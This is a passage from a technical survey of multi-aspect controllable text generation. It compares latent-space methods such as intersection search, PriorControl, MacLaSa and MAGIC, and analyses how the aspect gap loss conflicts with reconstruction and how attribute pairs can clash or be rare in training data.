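$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_t \sum_\tau \sum_{i \in I_\tau^t} \log p_{\pi_t}(a_\tau^t \mid \mathcal{H}_i)$$

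where $I_\tau^t$ is the set of sentences labelled with attribute $a_\tau^t$.

There is still the problem that film reviews, news items and online comments differ in so many ways that the encoder could put them in three separate regions, leaving no overlap to find. The *aspect gap loss* penalises the distance between the average encodings of each pair of aspects:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \sum_{t_1 < t_2} \left\lVert \frac{1}{|I^{t_1}|}\sum_{i \in I^{t_1}} \mathcal{H}_i - \frac{1}{|I^{t_2}|}\sum_{j \in I^{t_2}} \mathcal{H}_j \right\rVert_2$$

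Here $I^t$ is the set of all sentences of aspect $t$. Recomputing these averages over the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so the system uses the average of the current batch and stores the latest batch average for each of the other aspects. The total loss is $0.5\,\mathcal{L}_R + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_C + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_G$, and training takes about eight hours on one A100 GPU.

Matching the averages of two aspects doesn't guarantee that they intersect. If sentiment sentences were at −3 and 3 and topic sentences at −1 and 1, both averages would be zero and so would the loss, but the two aspects would share no point. The loss evidently still helps in practice, since removing it lowered average relevance by 6.5 points.

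### Running the search

For a request such as negative, sports and non-toxic, the search draws random points and keeps the 1,000 that lie closest, on average, to some sentence of each wanted attribute. It then moves every candidate $\tilde{\mathcal{H}}$ in rounds:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{H}}^{s+1} = \frac{\sum_t \omega_t\, \mathrm{mean}\big(N_K(\tilde{\mathcal{H}}^{s}, a_t)\big)}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

$N_K$ is the set of the $K$ sentences with attribute $a_t$ that are nearest to the candidate, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for that attribute. After 15 rounds, the method takes the ten candidates closest to their neighbours, picks one at random and turns it into a prefix. The prefix has 20 vectors per layer regardless of how many aspects the user requests, so any conflict between the attributes has to be resolved in the shared space before the prefix is made.

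In the one-dimensional example with equal weights and K = 5, every sentence counts as a neighbour. Any candidate moves to (1.4 + 6)/2 = 3.7 in one round and stays there, at the midpoint that Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid. With K = 1, a candidate at 3.7 moves to 5, the nearest point in both A and B, and stays there. In this example, even K = 2 is too large. The two points nearest to 5 are 5 and 1 in A, and 5 and 6 in B, so a candidate at 5 moves to their average, 4.25.

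Setting K = 1 also causes problems. A candidate that starts at 6 moves to 5.5, where 5 and 6 are equally near in B, and it may get stuck. Starting with many candidates and keeping the best ones solves this, but it doesn't correct bad labels. If the sentence at 5 in A were a positive one that someone had mislabelled, the search with K = 1 would settle exactly on that sentence.

The experiments show the same two dangers:

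| K | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 75.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 80.7 |
| 200 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 87.4 |
| 150 | 79.2 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 91.2 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 77.7 | 91.1 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 63.1 | 80.9 | 92.4 | 78.8 |

The training data has 5,000 sentences for each sentiment and 2,500 for each topic, so K = 5,000 includes every sentence and gives a weighted average of the centres. This average scores 75.5%, close to the 77.2% that Contrastive Prefixes score when joined end to end. This comparison is the best evidence for the distributional argument, because every row uses the same encoder, prefix network and GPT-2, and only the chosen point differs.

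However, I would not read much into the exact shape of the curve, partly because of the 3.4-point drop from K = 200 to K = 150.

The hand-set weights $\omega_t$ are another. Gu and colleagues tried up to eight settings for each combination, presumably with K at 200, and the best weights for other values of K may well differ. The weights were also far from equal, with the topic getting 12 parts out of 15 for positive, non-toxic world news.

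Gu and colleagues also plotted the encodings in two dimensions. The "world" sentences form a lopsided cloud with a long sparse tail and a separate cluster, and the sports sentences overlap with the positive and negative sentences only along thin edges. The plots are good evidence of the lopsidedness, because a symmetrical cloud would look symmetrical from any angle. They are weaker evidence of the overlaps, because clouds that are far apart in 768 dimensions can overlap when plotted in two. In one of the plots, positive and negative sentences seem to overlap, but they separate when plotted on their own.

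### The three-aspect comparison

In the main experiment, each method continued 35 openings five times for each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,400 texts per method. PPLM and GeDi steer the model's predictions while it writes, whereas MUCOCO and Mix&Match optimise a whole text for all the attributes at once.

| Method | Average | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Perplexity | Distinctness |
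|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 71.0 | 64.7 | 63.5 | 84.9 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| MUCOCO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 89.5 | 405.6 | 49.7 |
| Mix&Match | 79.7 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| GeDi | 81.4 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 94.2 | 116.6 | 75.1 |
| Contrastive Prefix, joined | 77.2 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 92.6 | 54.6 | 39.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix, jointly trained | 81.3 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 92.7 | 31.9 | 43.3 |
| Intersection search | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 28.4 | 49.5 |

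Intersection search leads by 6 points on average and has the lowest perplexity. Its results vary least between combinations, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points against 14.7 for GeDi. Three human raters rated it above GeDi and Contrastive Prefix on everything they scored. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.47 for sentiment, against 2.96 for GeDi and 2.84 for Contrastive Prefix, and 3.69 for fluency, against 3.08 and 2.26.

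Some of the lead may come from manual tuning. A full evaluation of one combination took about two minutes, so Gu and colleagues adjusted the weights for each one by hand. The search also didn't benefit every combination. For negative, non-toxic sports text, negative sentiment rose from 67.2% with jointly trained Contrastive Prefixes to 78.6% with the search, but sports and non-toxicity both fell from over 90% to about 80%.

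In the printed samples from intersections, the system responded to a request for negative text about science and technology with a disappointed film review that ended by mentioning the lack of a sound system. For negative world news, it generated a complaint about a movie involving Robert Kennedy. The aspect gap loss brings the averages of film reviews and news together, but the generated text can still read like one or the other.

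### Reshaping the space with an invertible map

If the attributes had simple shapes, averaging their centres would work without a search. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2023) therefore simplify the shapes in *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*. Their method, PriorControl, keeps the existing encoder, space and prefix network, and adds a *normalizing flow*, a network $\mathcal{F}$ whose steps can all be reversed exactly. Each point $x$ in the old space therefore corresponds to one point $z = \mathcal{F}(x)$ in a new one.

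If we squeeze the stretch between 1 and 5 to a quarter of its length for the same ten sentences, A becomes {0, 0, 1, 1, 2} and B becomes {2, 3, 3, 3, 4}. The averages are now 0.8 and 3, and their midpoint is 1.9. Undoing the squeeze turns 1.9 into 4.6, which is much closer to the meeting place at 5 than the original midpoint of 3.7.

The real flow learns its own stretching and squeezing. Training tries to make the encodings of each attribute $a$ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution $\pi(z \mid a)$ with its own centre $\mu_a$, using the rule for densities under a change of variables:

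$$p(x \mid a) = \pi(z \mid a)\,\left|\det \frac{d\mathcal{F}(x)}{dx}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the map expands the space around $x$. Training maximises the logarithm of this density over the labelled sentences, and each sentence needs only one label. To combine attributes, the method takes a weighted average of their centres, adds noise, and applies $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ to return to the original space. The prefix network then turns the resulting point into a prefix, from which GPT-2 generates the text.

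The determinant at a given point is the same for every attribute. Two attributes that are equally likely at $z$ are therefore equally likely at the matching $x$, and if one is more likely at $z$, it is also more likely at $x$. This usefully preserves the balance between attributes, but it does not guarantee that either is likely there. In the formal argument, a point has an attribute whenever the attribute's density there is above zero. A Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so by that definition every point has every attribute, and the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

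On the same three-aspect test, average relevance rose from 87.4% to 89.9%. It reached 92.2% with an extra step that moves the point towards higher density while keeping the attributes in balance. Perplexity was 34.7 without this step and 29.6 with it, and distinctness was slightly higher than for intersection search either way. Since the space and the decoder were unchanged, the improvement comes from how the point was chosen, including another round of hand-tuned weights. The improvement didn't extend to every pair of attributes, and relevance for business fell from 91.7% to 72.5% when the text also had to be positive. The method also needs similar amounts of data for each attribute and, according to the 2023 paper, does poorly with few examples.

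A smaller experiment with single attributes compares two ways of improving a point. Random points from the Gaussians gave 88.9% relevance for sentiment and 81.4% for topic. Moving them towards higher classifier scores changed relevance to 87.9% and 84.2%. Moving them towards higher density raised it to 99.8% and 99.6%, though distinctness fell from about 65 to 52. The classifier probably worked less well because it only has to separate positive from negative, so it can give a very high score to a point that resembles no real sentence.

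### Following classifiers through a compact space

*MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) does use classifiers to find the point, but in a smaller, 128-dimensional space built with a *variational autoencoder*. The encoder produces a small cloud for each sentence instead of a single point, and a penalty draws the clouds towards one standard Gaussian, which discourages empty gaps. The classification and aspect gap losses are the same as before. Training also updates GPT-2, so this is no longer control of a frozen model.

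After fixing the space, Ding and colleagues train a classifier for each aspect and define an energy that is low where all the classifiers see the wanted attributes:

$$E(z) = -\sum_n \lambda_n \log p_n(a_n \mid z)$$

where $\lambda_n$ sets the importance of aspect $n$. The sampler then follows an ordinary differential equation, which specifies the direction and speed of movement at every point:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\nabla_z E(z)$$

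The search runs time backwards from $T$ to 0, so $z$ moves toward lower energy, at a rate set by $\beta(t)$. The decoder then turns the final $z$ into text.

Ding and colleagues derive this equation from one used in diffusion models. The original has a term that keeps $z$ close to the standard Gaussian, but here another term cancels it exactly, leaving only the classifiers. Nothing in the final equation pulls $z$ back towards real sentences, so the starting point matters. Ding and colleagues take it from a small network trained to imitate real encodings. With these starting points, 58.2% of texts had both the right sentiment and the right topic. Starting from plain Gaussian noise reduced this to 37.8%. Using the network's starting points without moving them gave 13.2%, about the same as guessing among the eight combinations. Langevin dynamics, a common alternative that adds noise at every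 step, reached 26.9%.

The main comparison covered two sentiments and four topics, and a text counted as correct only if it had both the right sentiment and the right topic. LatentOps also uses classifiers to guide its search through an encoding space, but it has no loss to bring the aspects together.

| Method | Both attributes right | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
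| LatentOps | 44.41 | 26.11 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Intersection search | 49.79 | 12.48 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Mix&Match | 50.17 | 68.72 | 0.84 | 164.60 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 53.02 | 52.56 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| MacLaSa | 59.18 | 28.19 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Human raters scored MacLaSa higher than intersection search, giving it 3.54 against 2.67 for how well the text showed the attributes and 3.25 against 2.67 for fluency.

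Intersection search unexpectedly ranks behind Contrastive Prefix in the table. The stricter way of counting can't explain this. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, 86.7% of texts had the right sentiment and 84.8% the right topic, so at least 71.5% must have had both. Ding and colleagues found 49.8%. They used different classifiers, fewer openings and their own training sample, and may have tuned the search less carefully. Their samples suggest a collapse in variety, with many sentences repeating that the horse or the road "was bad in the first round". MacLaSa's advantage over a well-tuned search is therefore uncertain.

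Adding a new attribute to MacLaSa requires retraining the whole autoencoder, which Ding and colleagues list among its limitations. Intersection search has a similar drawback, because its encoder also learns which attributes to keep apart.

Both methods also rely on the training data to fill the region where attributes meet. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, add artificial points to this region. They split each encoding into a part for the labelled attribute and a part for an attribute predicted by a classifier, then swap the second part between sentences. For example, they can combine the topic part of a gloomy business report with the sentiment part of a cheerful sports report to get a point for positive business news. The rest of the method, including the search, follows Gu and colleagues.

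### Larger models and better-labelled data

All of these experiments used GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. Work on larger models has mostly controlled several aspects in other ways. For example, *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* steers with gated LoRA updates and uses an encoding space only afterwards, to check that texts with different sentiments and topics form separate groups.

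Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, come closer to the older idea. Their encoder gives each sentence a code with 32 numbers per aspect. A trained network uses the code to change the hidden vectors in every layer of a frozen model, which also has a small LoRA update. They tested this on models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, using restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender. As with the earlier systems, the code needs another source when there is no sentence to encode.

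The table gives their average accuracy over the four aspects for combinations that occurred in training. Guessing would give about 42.5%.

| How the code is chosen | GPT-2, 124M | LLaMA-3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the classifiers alone | 42.99 | 41.47 |
| Also penalise distance from the average training code | 57.52 | 52.91 |
| Also penalise distance from each wanted attribute's average | 60.74 | 52.73 |
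| Sample from a normalizing flow | 57.21 | 69.95 |
| Predict the average code for the combination | 67.7 | 81.7 |

Searching with the classifiers alone failed completely, even though the codes it found scored well on the classifiers. Those codes were 3.3 to 3.7 units from the training codes, compared with about 1 for a real sentence. In LLaMA, the resulting changes were 3.3 times as large as the hidden vectors in the first layer and 85 times as large in the last. This is consistent with MacLaSa's dependence on realistic starting points and with the poor results from classifiers in the PriorControl experiment.

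In the best and simplest method, a small network learns to predict the average code of all the training sentences with a given combination of labels. The case against averaging doesn't apply here, because this average includes only sentences that have all the wanted attributes, whereas joined modules average the centres of separate attributes. In the one-dimensional example, it would include only the sentences at 5.

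Averaging also removes what is specific to each sentence. On GPT-2 medium, codes varied more among sentences with the same labels (a standard deviation of 0.43 per dimension) than the averages did between combinations (0.33). Encoding a single real sentence with the right labels therefore worked less well than using the average on nearly every test. This may also be why intersection search worked best with 200 neighbours rather than one. The variation is less clearly a problem for PriorControl, which deliberately sampled close to the centres when combining attributes, whereas Bing and Shao's flow kept the full variation.

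The simple average was possible because every review had a label for all four aspects, the benchmark contained each combination equally often, and all the text came from one source, which avoided differences like those between film reviews and news. The network could also predict a usable code for a combination left out of training, with 76.1% accuracy on LLaMA. With three unrelated datasets that each label one aspect, there is no set of negative, non-toxic sports sentences to average, so the right region still has to be found by search.

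## When attribute losses pull against reconstruction

Intersection search can succeed only if training has brought the encodings of film reviews, news items and web comments close enough to overlap. The aspect gap loss pulls their averages together, but the reconstruction loss tends to keep them apart, because GPT-2 can rebuild a sentence more easily if the encoding shows whether it came from a film review or a report on oil prices. Gu and colleagues list this conflict among the limitations of their method and warn that a reliable intersection may be hard to find when the datasets differ too much.

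### A one-dimensional illustration

They don't measure the conflict, but a small invented model shows how it could work. Suppose every encoding is a single number, and reconstruction works best when one dataset has its centre at +1 and the other at −1. If training puts the centres at $+c$ and $-c$ instead, each dataset has a reconstruction loss of $(1-c)^2$, and the distance between the centres is $2c$. With weights $w_1$ for reconstruction and $w_3$ for the gap, the total is

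$$\mathcal{L}(c) = 2w_1(1-c)^2 + 2w_3c$$

which is lowest at

$$c = 1 - \frac{w_3}{2w_1}$$

With Gu and colleagues' weights of 0.5 and 0.3, $c$ is 0.7. Once $w_3$ reaches $2w_1$, both datasets collapse onto one centre, and a sentence's dataset can no longer be identified from its encoding. The losses in the real system have different scales, so the value 0.7 is not a prediction about it.

If the datasets differ more, so that reconstruction works best with centres at $+D$ and $-D$, the best $c$ becomes $D - w_3/(2w_1)$. The gap loss still moves each centre by only 0.3, which closes 30% of the gap when $D$ is 1 but 6% when $D$ is 5. A larger $w_3$ could close the whole gap, but the reconstruction loss would then be 25 times as high for $D = 5$ as for $D = 1$. When datasets are very different, a small weight therefore leaves them apart and a large one ruins reconstruction, which is the difficulty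 Gu and colleagues warn about.

Liu and colleagues instead use a squared distance in the gap loss. In the same model, the best $c$ is then $D\,w_1/(w_1+2w_3)$, so the loss closes the same proportion of any gap, 55% with these weights, and never fully merges the centres.

The model exaggerates the conflict by treating each dataset as a single point. Real encodings have 768 coordinates, so two datasets can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart, keeping both losses low.

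### What happens without each loss

Four studies removed the gap loss and the attribute classification loss one at a time. The most recent, *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, applies the gap loss to the last layer of a large model with gated LoRA updates. It has no autoencoder, so it uses next-token prediction instead of reconstruction. It also replaces the classifiers with a loss based on distances between attributes. The scores below measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

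| System | Score | All losses | No gap loss | No classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Average relevance | 87.4 | 80.9 | 62.3 |
| Ding and colleagues | Both attributes right | 59.18 | 51.18 | 47.54 |
| Liu and colleagues | Average relevance | 92.6 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| Gated LoRA, Qwen2-7B | Average over six tasks | 82.78 | 82.42 | 82.11 |
| Gated LoRA, Gemma-2-9B | Average over six tasks | 79.12 | 77.82 | 77.55 |

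In Gu and colleagues' system, removing the gap loss lowered sentiment relevance from 86.7% to 71.6% and topic relevance from 84.8% to 75.9%, while non-toxicity rose from 90.7% to 95.3%. They attribute the rise to the mostly non-toxic training data. Combining a sentiment with a topic is harder because it requires the datasets to overlap.

Removing the gap loss raised perplexity from 28.4 to 71.5, which Gu and colleagues describe as a small loss of fluency, though it is large by the standards of their own comparison. The removal may well have made the training sentences easier to reconstruct, but the system generates text from a point found by search. When the datasets lie far apart, that point falls in a sparse region where the prefix network has had little training. On this data, the gap loss therefore improved both control and fluency, though it may have conflicted with reconstruction without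 yet doing much harm.

Without the classification loss, sentiment relevance fell to 49.1% and topic relevance to 41.7%, and perplexity reached 473. The standard deviation of the sentiment score across combinations was 49.8 points, close to the largest possible for that average. Each combination must therefore have scored near 0% or 100%, most likely because the system produced the same sentiment regardless of which one was requested. Gu and colleagues explain that sentences with different attributes received almost the same encoding. GPT-2 then had to reconstruct different sentences from nearly identical prefixes, so training oscillated and the model could hardly write a complete text. The classification loss therefore helps reconstruction here by keeping the encodings distinct.

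The gap loss may have contributed to this collapse. An encoder can reduce this loss by shrinking the whole space as well as by aligning the averages, since halving every coordinate halves every distance. Testing this requires removing both losses from the same system, which Gu and colleagues did not do. The gated LoRA study did, and found no sign of harm from the gap loss alone. With neither loss, Qwen2-7B scored 81.83 and Gemma-2-9B 77.48, slightly below their scores with only the gap loss.

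#### Smaller effects in later systems

When Ding and colleagues removed the classification loss, 47.5% of texts still had both attributes right, against 12.5% for guessing. That doesn't support their claim that the space collapsed completely. Control did become erratic, with the standard deviation across runs rising from 0.8 to 12.7 points. Perplexity stayed between 27.9 and 28.5 whichever loss they removed, a difference well within the variation between runs.

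Their design probably explains why so little went wrong. The variational autoencoder's penalty has part of the same effect as the gap loss. The classifiers that guide generation are added after the latent space is fixed, so they can use whatever separation between attributes remains.

Liu and colleagues ran their ablations on news data in which negative items outnumbered positive ones by seven to three. Topic scores fell most, from 88.5% to 81.0% without the gap loss and to 76.5% without the classification loss. They give no perplexity for these versions, but their complete system had a perplexity of 55.3 on balanced data, against 28.4 for the original intersection search. They suggest that their extra losses, which separate the sentiment part of an encoding from the topic part, pull similar points together within an aspect and so push the aspects further apart. If so, an attribute loss was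 partly counteracting the gap loss, a second conflict besides the one with reconstruction.

On the large models, the gap loss hardly mattered. Removing it lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 0.36 points, which is within chance for a test of this size, and Gemma-2-9B's by 1.30 points. The training data is a more likely reason than model size. GPT-4 wrote the training texts for all six tasks, including over 12,000 for requests that combined sentiment with topic. The gap between datasets from one source is much smaller than the gap between film reviews and news items, so the loss has less to reduce.

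### Why reconstruction should stay imperfect

Gu and colleagues prefer the reconstruction loss not to converge too well, as long as the text remains fluent. The encoding has to contain the attributes, but perfect reconstruction would require it to contain everything else too. For a disappointed review of a film about Robert Kennedy, that would include the name, the plot and the exact wording. None of this helps a user who wants negative sports text, and much of it marks the sentence as a film review, which makes it harder for its encoding to overlap with those of news text.

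They offer this as a design principle but don't test it by stopping training at different points. The principle has a limit, because if the prefix network learns too little about real sentences, a point in the right region won't produce readable text. The version without the classification loss shows how bad the output can get when reconstruction fails.

### When two gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients *conflicting* when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. When gradients conflict, a small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible raises the other.

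Conflict between gradients is not harmful by itself. If the aim is to minimise the sum of two losses, adding their gradients gives the right direction even when they conflict. At the best compromise, the two gradients usually cancel exactly, as they do at $c = 0.7$ in the illustration. According to Yu and colleagues, conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the sum, and the curvature means that a step reduces the dominant loss less than expected and increases the other loss more than expected.

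Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, it replaces $g_1$ with

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

and does the same for $g_2$, using the original $g_1$. Take $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their plain sum is $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_1$ and so makes no immediate progress on the first loss. After projection the gradients are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their sum, $(0.5, 1.5)$, improves both losses.

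Projection can't help when the gradients are exactly opposed, because it then reduces both to zero. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the sum or a point of exact opposition. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. In the one-dimensional illustration, the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between 0 and 1, so training that started at $c = 0.2$ would stay there, whatever the weights. A real encoder has millions of parameters and more room to satisfy both losses, but the example shows that projection can lead to a different compromise from the one the weights specify.

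With three losses, as in Gu and colleagues' system, projecting a gradient away from one conflict can create another. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which the combined update always conflicts with at least one objective. *Recon* (2023) found that methods of this kind reduced the number of conflicts only slightly during training, and sometimes increased it. It instead finds the parameters where conflict is worst and gives each task its own copy of them, which for attribute control would be a step back towards separate modules.

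#### Evidence from language models

Whether projection is worth trying depends on how much the gradients conflict, and studies of language models disagree on this because their training setups differ. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale training on several tasks, where gradients are mostly aligned or nearly perpendicular. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), the cosine between the gradients of a user's task and a safety objective was 0.02 when the user's data was clean, but conflict grew as the share of harmful examples rose. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one shared model both to select database columns and to write queries, and the two gradients conflicted often throughout training.

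Gradients that differ in size need a different treatment from gradients that conflict in direction. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) examines a model that both interprets and produces images. The model's gradients for the two tasks were nearly perpendicular but unequal in size, so PCGrad, which removes only the conflicting part of a gradient, gave almost the same update as adding the two gradients.

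The aspect gap loss resembles the harmful-data case more than ordinary multi-task training, since it acts directly against information that reconstruction uses. Conflict is therefore plausible, but checking for it would require computing the cosine on Gu and colleagues' encoder. This would take little compute and would also show whether one loss dominates.

### Which remedies have had a test

Multi-aspect control methods typically use fixed loss weights. Gu and colleagues left their three weights at the initial settings and tuned only the amount of noise added to the encodings. Liu and colleagues kept the same weights, Ding and colleagues set all of theirs to 1, and the gated LoRA system used 0.7 for next-token prediction, 0.2 for the gap and 0.1 for the attribute loss. The ablations remove a loss entirely, so they show that it helps but not what weight works best. Training with five or six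 values of $w_3$ and reporting reconstruction, relevance and perplexity for each would test the conflict most directly.

Staged training has been tested only partially. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* trains the flow that reshapes the space only after fixing the encoder and prefix network, so the flow can't damage reconstruction. Ding and colleagues' later classifiers can't damage it either. But both methods start from a space that already contains the compromise between the gap loss and reconstruction. A reversible map can't repair a bad compromise, because two sets of points that don't overlap before the map won't overlap after it. A fuller test of staging would train for reconstruction first and add the gap loss gradually, which none of these systems did.

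None of them used gradient projection either. The nearest evidence comes from preference training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adjusts conflicting gradients while following the weights a user has set, and reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) normalises the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness before combining them, and reports the best balance among the methods it compared. Both work with preferences about the same kind of answer, so neither had to combine unrelated datasets.

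Larger batches address a narrower problem, the error in estimating each aspect's centre from a single batch. Gu and colleagues chose batches of 128 because larger ones give better estimates. Suppose two datasets have exactly the same centre and every coordinate varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The averages of two batches of 128 would still lie about $3.5\sigma$ apart in 768 dimensions, so the gap loss would penalise a gap that doesn't exist. Batches of 512 would halve this error. For smaller graphics cards, Gu and colleagues suggest accumulating sentences over several batches before each update, though this requires more training epochs. Neither option reduces a real difference between the datasets, and Gu and colleagues publish no comparison of batch sizes.

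### Control against fluency in recent work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure a related trade-off between how strongly a method enforces attributes and how good the text is. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) tested methods on writing sentences that combine two kinds of trait, as in "confident and caring". Supervised fine-tuning met the requirement 99.87% of the time with varied wording, at a perplexity of about 68. Ctrl-G, which enforces constraints during generation, brought perplexity down to about 30 but used only 13 different pairs of traits. When Ctrl-G had to include only one of the two traits, perplexity fell to about 20, and no sentence contained both. Low perplexity here partly reflects bland text, so the differences in perplexity don't measure how much control reduces quality.

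The trade-off also depends on the method. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) plans the meaning of a continuation in an encoding space before the model writes any words. It controlled sentiment better than DExperts, which adjusts word choices directly, and produced more varied language, even at strong settings. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) replaces a fixed control strength with one that the system learns to vary during generation. The loss weights might be varied in a similar way, although both studies adjust control during generation, while the gap loss acts earlier, when the encoder learns where to put each sentence.

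## Attribute pairs that clash, are rare or were never seen together

Averages hide large differences between requests. Intersection search reached 86.7% for sentiment overall, but Gu and colleagues' breakdown by request ranged from 69.7% for negative world news to 99.9% for negative business news. A low score may come from interference between modules. It can also come from the pair of attributes, which may clash, be rare or never have been seen together, and these three problems look the same in the results.

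Two attributes may clash. Gu and colleagues remark that one can hardly praise people and offend them at once. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter example, German text in title case. German spelling capitalises nouns and leaves most other words in lower case, so German text in title case is misspelled, and no amount of training can remove the conflict.

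The attributes may be compatible but rare together. Liu and colleagues point out that world and business news in the AGNews collection leans negative because so much of it reports things like war or inflation. Positive business news exists, but a model that learns from this collection is trained on fewer examples of it. More balanced data should help.

A pair may also be ordinary but missing from the training set. For example, a model may have seen only positive reviews in the past tense and negative reviews in the present tense, and then have to write a positive review in the present tense. Researchers call the ability to handle such new combinations *compositional generalization*.

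### The case of positive business news

The table shows part of Gu and colleagues' breakdown. Each cell gives sentiment relevance, then topic relevance, for 175 texts that also had to be non-toxic.

| Request | GeDi | Contrastive Prefix, joined | Contrastive Prefix, jointly trained | Intersection search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, business | 94.9 / 75.7 | 51.6 / 70.0 | 56.0 / 79.2 | 99.9 / 96.7 |
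| Positive, business | 57.6 / 54.3 | 51.9 / 73.1 | 87.4 / 41.7 | 87.6 / 91.7 |
| Negative, world | 94.7 / 80.0 | 32.4 / 50.3 | 65.5 / 80.6 | 69.7 / 71.7 |
| Positive, world | 53.7 / 61.4 | 77.6 / 46.8 | 93.5 / 64.8 | 80.5 / 58.0 |

When business was the only attribute requested, GeDi scored 75.7% for business relevance and a single prefix scored 93.5%. Adding positive sentiment lowered business relevance to 54.3% for GeDi and to 41.7% for jointly trained Contrastive Prefixes, while intersection search kept it at 91.7%. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that few business reports are positive, and that their search finds those few and generates more text like them. The two attributes at least don't clash, since one system could produce the combination most of the time.

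Rarity is consistent with GeDi's results, because GeDi did far better on negative business news, the common pair, than on positive business news, the rare one. It fits the prefix results less well. Averaged over sentiment and topic, the jointly trained prefixes scored 67.6% on negative business news and 64.6% on positive, so the common pair was hardly easier. The joined prefixes averaged 62.5% on positive business news, about the same as the jointly trained ones, but their text kept the topic and lost the sentiment. The drop to 41.7% therefore partly reflects which attribute was lost.

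A sample text suggests another reason, which is that the training data for two attributes can clash even when the attributes themselves are compatible. Asked for positive business news beginning "In brief", the jointly trained prefixes produced "it is the best movie I have ever seen". The "positive" prefix was trained on film reviews, and a text can't easily be both a film review and a business report.

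Hand-tuned weights, which gave business 9 parts out of 12, helped intersection search somewhat here. Even with tuning, world relevance reached only 58.0% for positive world news. In Liu and colleagues' later comparison of nine methods on the same data, none exceeded 79.4% for world relevance when the text also had to be positive, whereas the best reached 98.3% when it had to be negative. The topic classifier may be partly responsible, since it was also trained on AGNews and might be less likely to label a cheerful text as world news.

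### Correlation without any modules to interfere

Negative sentiment also tends to lower non-toxicity. With intersection search, non-toxicity averaged 85.7% for the four negative combinations and 95.8% for the four positive ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on the method: it was 11 points for PPLM but little more than 1 point for GeDi. Text can be negative without insulting anyone, as in a gloomy sentence about a budget cut, and negative business news still scored 96.8% with intersection search.

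Such gaps appear even with intersection search, which gives the model a single prefix, so they cannot all come from interference between a "negative" module and a "non-toxic" one.

Liu and colleagues provide an even better comparison, with no control modules involved. They asked a mid-2023 version of ChatGPT for the same eight combinations, using a written prompt and a few examples of each attribute. Non-toxicity was about 94% for negative requests and 99% for positive ones. Business relevance was 86.0% with negative sentiment and 70.5% with positive, while world relevance was 67.2% with negative and 54.6% with positive. For sports and technology, relevance differed by less than 2 points between the two sentiments. This pattern matches the bias in the news data.

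Correlation in the language, or in the classifiers that score it, can evidently produce a gap of 15 points by itself. The gap for business was 37.5 points with jointly trained Contrastive Prefixes, so interference may well have added to it, but the two gaps come from different systems and can't simply be subtracted. Measuring interference requires comparing modules trained separately with modules trained together on the same pair of attributes, as in Huang and colleagues' definition, because a drop specific to one pair could also come from correlation.

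### MAGIC: making the missing examples

Liu and colleagues treat rarity as a defect of the training data that one can repair in the encoding space. Their system, MAGIC, is the one that adds artificial points to the space used for intersection search. It splits each news item's encoding into a topic part and a sentiment part:

$$Z = h_{\text{topic}} + h_{\text{sentiment}}$$

Swapping sentiment parts between items gives *counterfactual* encodings, which stand in for combinations that are scarce in the data.

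This works only if each part contains its own attribute and nothing of the other. A classification loss makes the topic recoverable from the topic part and the sentiment from the sentiment part, but it doesn't stop information from leaking between them. Two further losses do that by swapping parts:

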